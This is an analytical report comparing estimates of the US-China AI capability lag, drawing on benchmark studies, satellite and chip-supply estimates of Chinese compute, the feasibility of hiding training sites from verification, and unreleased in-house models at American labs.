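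CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini for the cost comparison makes sense for a buyer looking for the cheapest American alternative, and the model's rating of 749 was fairly close to V4 Pro's. The choice is less helpful to someone who wants to know how efficient Chinese developers have become. The cost comparison does not affect the calculated lag.

### The estimates side by side

In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), an early attempt to estimate the lag in months, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future put it at three to six months and judged that it was shrinking. The report relied on expert opinion and on public Elo ratings, which rank models by head-to-head comparisons.

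Epoch AI has the longest record, with the lag calculated for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model matched GPT-4. In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, but Alibaba also keeps some of its models closed.

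Government testers have evaluated several other models. In December 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but did not estimate how many months it lagged. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, took its figure for open models from external data. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used much the same method as the V4 Pro evaluation.

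Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 prompted new estimates of the gap between Chinese and US models. The blogger scaling01 placed it on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts expressed the gap as a percentage, as reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and so did the state-owned newspaper China Daily in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

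The latest estimates differ. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, put the lag at up to nine months. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it at 93 days. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also from December, found that the lag in hacking had stayed roughly the same.

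| Date | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Public Elo ratings and expert opinion | 3–6 months |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software tasks |
| December 2025 | AISI | External data on open models | 4–8 months |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Daily lag since 2023 | Average 7 months, range 4–14 |
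| April 2026 | Stanford, in The Next Web | Best American against best Chinese model | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, item response theory | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open against closed models since January | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, item response theory | Level with a US model 6 months older |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on hacking | 4–7 months |
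| July 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Performance shortfall in June | 6% |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on two indexes | 1.2–1.6 months on one, 4.4–5.3 on the other |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 on hacking | 32% on a test where GLM-5.2 scored 24%; far below the top US models |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Performance gap between top models | Around 3% |
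| November 2026 | Ahmed | News analysis | Up to 9 months |
| December 2026 | EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index | 93 days |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks | Level with a US model about 4 months older |

The nine-month figure deserves less weight than it might seem to, because it is an upper limit and sounds more like a forecast than a measurement. According to the headline of Ahmed's article, Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". Ahmed attributes this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other things. The article appeared on Tom's Hardware, which had earlier reported a Mozilla estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

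### How a 3% gap can be a four-month lag

China's lag tends to look smaller as a percentage than in months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a score of 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring American model at the time, 162.5, a difference of about 3%. But the best score on this index has been rising by 14 points a year, so 5.2 points is more than four months of progress. Release dates give a similar lag, since the first American model to beat K3's score, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out on 5 March, more than four months before K3.

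The 3% gap means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would be 8% apart, but the lag in months would not change.

Benchmarks scored from 0 to 100% have a real zero but also a ceiling. By CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies its odds of success by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a lead of 43 percentage points. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, a lead of less than five points. As models improve, they all approach 100% on older tests, so the percentage gap shrinks even if China stays exactly eight months behind.

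This may account for some of the fall in Stanford's figure since May 2023. The Next Web compares a gap of 2.7% now with 17.5–31.6 percentage points then, but the two figures may not be in the same unit. The published percentages also disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence called 6% in June a record low two months after Stanford had published 2.7%, and China Daily reported about 3% as the lowest on record in October, so they must be using different records.

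### Which exam the models sit

Developers' own results are consistently more favorable than those of outside testers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two Anthropic models that were one and two months old. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the software test that Z.ai could not have seen. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test, no better than the older V4 Pro, which scored 44%. Epoch AI finds the same pattern among open models generally and suspects that their developers tune them more heavily for public benchmarks.

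Estimates of the gap depend as much on which subject is tested as on secrecy. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by half a percentage point on a broad test of knowledge and by more than 33 points on a set of hacking problems. An analyst could use the first result to argue that China had caught up, or the second to argue that it was far behind.

Coverage of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly the choice of tests can change press accounts of the gap. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. On 20 July, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Four days later, *China’s Kimi K3 well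 behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 had scored 32.2% on a hacking test, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

In that test, each model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41. K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, where it finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so those models could do more in the tests than they would for an ordinary customer.

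The two indexes that scaling01 used also reward different things. The company Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are useful in daily work and which K3 does well. Epoch AI's index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, much as CAISI does. K3 lagged by about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months on Epoch AI's.

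Even the same agency does not always use the same benchmarks. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, based on tests that included ARC-AGI-2, one of the model's worst results. Two months later, it assessed GLM-5.2 without ARC-AGI-2 but with a new hacking test, and estimated a lag of about six months. GLM-5.2 may well have been a better model, but some of the apparent two-month gain could be due to the change in benchmarks.

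Outside tests can also underestimate Chinese models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

### When to start counting

Estimates of the lag can differ even when they use the same benchmarks, because they depend on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. In its study of open and closed models, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark data at random and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these runs. This rule is lenient because a model that is probably still worse can pass. It gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with six months if the open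 model must have the higher score outright.

The average difference over that period was eight points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also compares eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So four, six, seven and eight and a half months are all reasonable estimates of the same gap.

Small choices in method can change the estimated lag by months. Epoch AI measures the lag from the last day when the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, and it treats scores within one point as equal. V4 Pro is 0.8 points below GPT-5, so GPT-5 counts as no better. V4 Pro's lag is therefore measured from October 2025, when OpenAI released the slightly stronger GPT-5 Pro, instead of from August, which shortens it from eight and a half months to about six and a half. If GPT-5 Pro had scored a tenth of a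 point lower, it would also have counted as equal, and the lag would have been just over five months.

The date of the estimate matters too, because the lag falls suddenly when a Chinese developer releases a strong model and then grows by a day every day until the next one. By Epoch AI's scores and rule, China was about seven months behind on 15 July 2026. The release of Kimi K3 the next day cut the lag to less than four and a half months. Most people measure the lag just after a big Chinese release, when China looks closer than it would later on.

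ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released stronger models in the meantime.

These estimates also compare models that developers have released or let outsiders test. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who estimates that it was about as capable as Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Counting from February instead of June would put a Chinese model that reached the same level three and a half months further behind. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so it is hard to know how much to correct for this, or even in which direction.

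### What this means for a two-month lag

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, American officials estimate that DeepCent is two months behind and rely heavily on that estimate. For Kimi K3, a real model, the estimated lag changes by more than three months depending only on which index is used. Among studies that measure the lag in months and test models on demanding tasks, most recent estimates fall between four and eight months.

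This knowledge makes it unlikely that China has already drawn level in released models or is years behind. It is probably good enough for deciding how strict export controls should be, but it would not be good enough for the committee. With an error of two months either way, a best estimate of six months would put the United States clearly ahead, but a best estimate of two months would mean the two countries could be anywhere from level to four months apart.

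The statistical uncertainty alone is large. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points, which is more than four months of progress at the recent rate. Some of that error probably affects American models in the same way, so the lag should be a little more certain than this suggests, but not certain enough to settle a disagreement over two months.

The studies also differ on whether China is catching up. scaling01 fitted trend lines to both indexes, and these project that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's. The same trends suggest that China would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch, although K3 lagged by only about five months.

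All of this uncertainty remains even when testers have access to the model. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot had not yet published the weights and its hosting limited what testers could do. UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so its estimate had a wider margin of error than that of any other model in the comparison. American testers could not query DeepCent's newest model at all.

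## What chips, data centres and electricity reveal

A government that cannot test a rival's newest model can still try to count the machines that trained it. Arnold warns that hardware is a poor guide to ability, but hardware is the hardest part of an AI project to hide, and private researchers have measured much of it from public sources. Some estimate how many chips each data centre could hold. Others add up the chips a country has bought, made or smuggled, often without knowing where they are.

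### From a photograph to a chip count

Epoch AI keeps a public map of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news reports, satellite images and their own earlier work. They then study the images alongside building permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

The most useful clue is usually the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the machinery that removes that heat sits outdoors. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site can handle from the number and diameter of the fans and the size of the cooling units. TechSpot reported the group's warning that the estimate can vary by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

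Construction also gives some advance notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with the milestones their owners announced, to help forecast how long later sites will take to build.

Images reveal much less about who is using a building and for what. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes how American technology companies get local governments to sign secrecy agreements so that residents don't learn who is building nearby. Even for a known site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the user as "speculative".

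Thermal cameras can show whether a data centre is running. Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) presents a heat image of a very large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, whose owner mines bitcoin. The image is detailed enough to show cooling systems and substations. A similar image of a Chinese site would show that the machines were busy, but heat alone would not show whether they were training AI or mining bitcoin.

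### One site worked through

Suppose that analysts find a site in China and estimate that it draws 100 megawatts. To turn this into a number of chips, they need to know how much power each chip takes. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts an Nvidia H100 at about one kilowatt in use, counting its share of the server, and adds 30–110% for cooling. That makes 1.3–2.1 kilowatts per chip. Large data centres usually cool their chips more efficiently than small ones, so 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable guess:

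100 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 70,000 chips

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they reach 40% of that speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds:

70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 60 times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives as roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The analysts could now say the site is big enough to train a model much larger than R1.

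They would have had to guess several things to reach that answer. The owner might use half the chips to serve customers, or train for 50 days instead of 100, and either would halve the answer. The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that the Omaha site has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects 395 megawatts and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Power would rise by two-thirds while compute more than quadrupled, because newer chips do more with each watt. Analysts who watched only the cooling plant would miss most of the increase in compute.

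Better algorithms do not change how a data centre looks from outside. Suppose the developer finds methods that get the same ability from a third of the compute. The site still draws 100 megawatts and performs 2.4 × 10^26 operations, but the resulting model is as good as one that would have taken 7.3 × 10^26 with the old methods. Or the developer could match the old model in 33 days at the same site, or with 23,000 chips at a 33-megawatt site. A foreign analyst who assumed the old methods would underestimate the stronger model and might not think the smaller site worth watching.

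Parshall uses a threefold gain as the current yearly rate of improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a twofold error in the power estimate is equivalent to seven or eight months of algorithmic progress, while two months of progress corresponds to only about 20% more compute. To support a claim like "two months behind", analysts would need to measure the rival's hardware far more precisely than anyone can from a photograph, even if they knew its algorithms perfectly.

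### Following the chips

Counting chips avoids some of these problems, because only a few companies make the best ones and most of those companies publish accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have made, then divides those chips among owners using financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own research on data centres. By this count, five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute.

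Because chip smuggling is secret, researchers have to rely on cases that have come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a dozen alleged cases from indictments and newspaper investigations, adding up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites.

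It is hard to estimate how much chip smuggling goes undetected. If investigators detect a quarter of it, each chip they find represents four smuggled in total. If they detect 80%, each represents 1.25. Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, with a range of 10–80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of black-market sellers reporters had found by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

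Governments can also check customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is suspiciously large and consistent with smuggling, although countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

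A buyer can evade this tracking by using shell companies, splitting orders among small brokers or renting chips abroad. Intelligence agencies can investigate further than Epoch AI can. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that agencies use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring, which might expose a developer that owned no chips.

### How much compute China has

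The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026. It adds up four sources of chips.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
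| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The analyst, Aqib Zakaria, acknowledges how uncertain some of these figures are. He raised his median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

A day later, in a second article under the same title, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand, so the agreement is encouraging, though the second admitted that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

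Other estimates are very different. Epoch AI says that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, whereas ChinaTalk's total comes to about 14%. In a post defending *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project put China's 2024 share at about 15%.

Most of the difference between 5% and 14% comes from what each estimate counts. Epoch AI's 5%, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Adding Epoch AI's own estimate of 660,000 for smuggling and ChinaTalk's estimate of roughly a million for remote access gives 2.8 million again. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. Still, two advisers who gave an official these different percentages would not necessarily disagree.

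An official Chinese speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit arithmetic, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If he meant 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, it is equivalent to only about 800,000.

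Using public information, *AI 2027* predicted more than a year in advance that China would have three million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and this prediction held up well. But the national total doesn't show how much compute one developer can use. AI Futures Project thought DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, while in the *AI 2027* scenario a single national project soon has most of China's compute.

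### What China can make for itself

Estimates of future compute depend heavily on Huawei, China's leading chip designer for AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so the 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Epoch AI reached 1.5 million by counting memory. A leading AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly, and China cannot yet make many of them. Epoch AI asked how many chips Huawei could finish with each supply it might have:

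- 750,000 with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories make in quantity
- 430,000 with Samsung memory stockpiled before the end of 2024 and memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with other smuggled memory

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same total. The number could still be quite inaccurate, since it depends on a stockpile and smuggling that outsiders cannot inspect. Huawei's output would reach 6% of Nvidia's at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

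Even the highest estimate leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia, so an intelligence agency could be quite wrong about Huawei and still give sensible advice about the balance of compute. It would have more trouble with foreign chips. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's H200, but shipments had stalled by February, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

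### DeepSeek's chips and the $5.6 million run

The best-known dispute about a Chinese developer's hardware comes partly from confusion about what was being counted. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the export version of the H100. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the training total at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. The widely quoted $5.576 million is that total multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, not an amount DeepSeek paid.

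Outsiders can check whether the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run are plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter (a learned number the model uses at each step) for each token of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The reported chip-hours would be enough if the chips ran at about a third of their maximum 16-bit speed. That level of efficiency is ordinary, so the claim about the final run is believable.

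Outside claims that DeepSeek has tens of thousands of chips refer to its whole stock. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Hopper chips include the H100, the H800 and the H20, which does arithmetic at only about 15% of the H100's speed. Depending on the mix, 50,000 Hopper chips could be equivalent to anywhere from 7,500 to 50,000 H100s. People who repeated the estimate as 50,000 H100s were assuming the top of that range.

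Both claims could easily be true. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips as fast as the H800, those chips could have supplied the 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 in less than three days. The company would have used them the rest of the time for experiments, failed runs, other models and customers.

AI Futures Project writes that DeepSeek's "real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion". This is a fair correction to the idea that anyone could build a DeepSeek for $6 million, but the figure matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of what all the company's servers cost. Calling it the real cost of one model is misleading, since DeepSeek could use the same servers for the next one.

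A senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of high-end Nvidia chips and had tried to get H100s through shell companies in Southeast Asia, as Asia Times reported. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (December 2025) described a more elaborate scheme alleged by The Information's unnamed sources, in which companies installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, waited for inspectors to leave, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers", according to The Decoder.

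Two months later a senior Trump administration official confirmed that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but would not say how the US government knew any of this.

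This is the best public sign that the US government can find out what hardware a Chinese developer uses. The official named the type of chip, which a satellite could not have identified, and a probable location. But the official also had a policy to defend, and nobody outside the government can check the claim.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the plan, that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. If each is equivalent to half an H100, the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly 40 times the size of the V3 cluster. It would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so an agency that doubted the report could check whether Huawei's other customers faced shortages.

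### Could a large project stay hidden?

In *AI 2027*, the US government knows where China's main AI site is. A government could try to hide such a site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre must be to escape each detection method.

Satellites are good at spotting data centres larger than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, but its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's, and a site with 100 fits entirely in a shipping container.

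The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the sample contained only ordinary data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

That range covers some very capable projects. Under the worked example's assumptions, in 100 days 10,000 H100s could supply about nine times the compute used to train R1. With 100,000, a developer could train a larger model than it could at the 100-megawatt site.

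Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that anyone could easily put a data centre underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats this as a more realistic possibility and describes hypothetical sites in mines or excavated caverns, with their own power supply and construction disguised as civil engineering. It also finds that a government could in principle train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but a finished site would be much harder to find. The main obstacle to training underwater is that large runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are very difficult there but fairly easy in a mine.

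Chip records set a rough upper limit on how much computing power anyone could hide. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, researchers can trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A secret frontier-scale project may soon need more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as China had in total by ChinaTalk's estimate.

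But a project aimed only at a fixed level of ability gets easier to hide every year. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match the model from the worked example with a twenty-seventh of the compute. This would take about 2,600 chips and less than four megawatts, well under the threshold for satellite detection.

### Splitting the work

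A developer could also divide a large project among many small buildings. In ordinary training, thousands of chips update one copy of the model together and exchange data constantly, so developers put them in the same place. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own full copy and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Parshall's simulations suggest that this adds very little to the total compute unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections, though nobody knows exactly how much it would add for frontier models.

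The 70,000 chips in the worked example would fit in 35 islands of 2,048 chips each, the same number as in DeepSeek's V3 cluster. By Parshall's figures, each island would draw a little over three megawatts, and satellites would probably not detect it.

Parshall proposes searching for AI islands through the electricity grid. Most businesses use much more power by day than at night, while an AI island runs around the clock. Even a small island of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and its steady use would stand out on a business's own meter. Utilities already find illegal loads of this size. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, typically at 20–40 kilowatts each. The utility cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power that entered each part of the network with what the meters there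 recorded.

A site of AI chips is much harder to find if it sits behind the electricity meter of a factory that uses several times as much power. Parshall counts only about fifty American industrial plants big enough to hide a single site of 20,000 chips, few enough for inspectors to visit. China makes more than half of the world's steel and aluminium, so it presumably has many more such plants.

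The bigger difficulty is that these methods need the utility's data. An American agency could get this data at home, and a treaty might oblige China to share its own, but without a treaty the agency would have to steal it. Parshall also leaves out projects that generate their own power. Grid monitoring would therefore be much more useful to a country proving that it was obeying an agreement than to a rival checking on a country that had not signed one.

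### Hiding in an ordinary cloud

The simplest way to hide a training run may be to put it in a known data centre. Cloud companies run many customers' work in the same buildings, and satellite images don't show whose work is running. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia, and the Chinese government could train a secret model in the data centres of China's technology companies.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. One reader replied that distance should not matter much for training, and that Chinese limits on exporting user data were probably a bigger barrier. The reader seems right about distance, since a developer can copy the training data to the foreign site once and then train the model there.

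Weijers, Veld and Baker examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The US government could require those companies to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, but it could not require the same of Alibaba for its data centres in China.

### Which methods are ready

Governments can already use satellites and chip records without the rival's permission. Counting the chips inside a data centre is technically simple, but the rival has to let inspectors in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because a training run can be distributed across many sites.

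Most of the more sophisticated methods in that report still need years of research. Chips that report their location need better protection, since a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Devices that could be fitted to existing chips to check what they are doing might take less than two years to design and test. Countries would also need a data centre that both sides trusted, where inspectors could rerun part of a training job without exposing its secrets.

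Researchers disagree about whether power use can reveal what chips are doing. The *Mechanisms* report considers this difficult if a state is trying to deceive the observer. Parshall cites later work that distinguished training from ordinary use by the rhythm of a facility's power draw. Parshall thinks the signal is also visible further up the grid, but found no public data from the type of meter that utilities use there, so this claim remains untested.

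None of these tools would detect the small experiments that produce better algorithms. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Some ideas work only at a larger scale, and testing them takes more chips and leaves more evidence. But eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. To learn about these experiments, a government would need information from the people running them.

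## What stays hidden inside AI companies

A government that has counted a rival's chips and tested its published models still doesn't know which models the rival keeps in-house, how it built them, or what it took from other companies. Any of these could change the estimate of the rival's lag by months. The best evidence for the size of this effect comes from American companies, whose staff talk fairly freely about models that nobody outside the company can use.

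### Models that stay in-house

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally, largely because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so for six weeks outsiders had no official confirmation that the model was in use. Most outsiders had to wait until June to try a model as strong.

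*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes an earlier case. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it planned to withhold that model for months. Anyone who tested GPT-5 and assumed it was OpenAI's best model would have underestimated the company's capabilities in mathematics.

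*Model access for third parties*, a post about how outsiders fall behind insiders, treats models that never come out as a worse problem than models that come out late. They are also worse for an intelligence analyst, who can correct for a delay if she knows how long it was:

lag between in-house models = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose that the best Chinese release matches an American model released four months earlier. If the American company used its model in-house for three and a half months before release, and the Chinese company held its own for one month, the Chinese company reached that level in-house six and a half months after the American one. If the Chinese company held its model for five months, the in-house lag is only two and a half months. An American official can ask a company such as Anthropic about the American delay, but would probably need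 espionage to learn the Chinese one.

The choice of starting date already affects official claims. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote in a November 2026 report that an American developer had tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The developer reported in September that the model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous to release "just five months earlier". The committees concluded that China was no longer safely six months behind in cyber security. The five months are counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. The gap is between six and seven months if counted from February, when Anthropic's staff got the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking,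 though it may use different dates.

By the autumn of 2026, American companies were announcing results from models that nobody outside could use. Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), a Chinese article on the debate inside these companies, reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with an unreleased GPT model. It also reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude.

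A proof produced by a company's AI model shows a foreign analyst the least that the model can do. It doesn't show how good the model is at other tasks, what the proof cost, or how long the company had the model before announcing the result. An analyst who assumes the model was new when the company announced the result would date it too late, perhaps by months.

More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The published mathematics supports their account, but none of them gave the difference in months. A Chinese reader would know that a lag computed from releases was too short, but not by how much.

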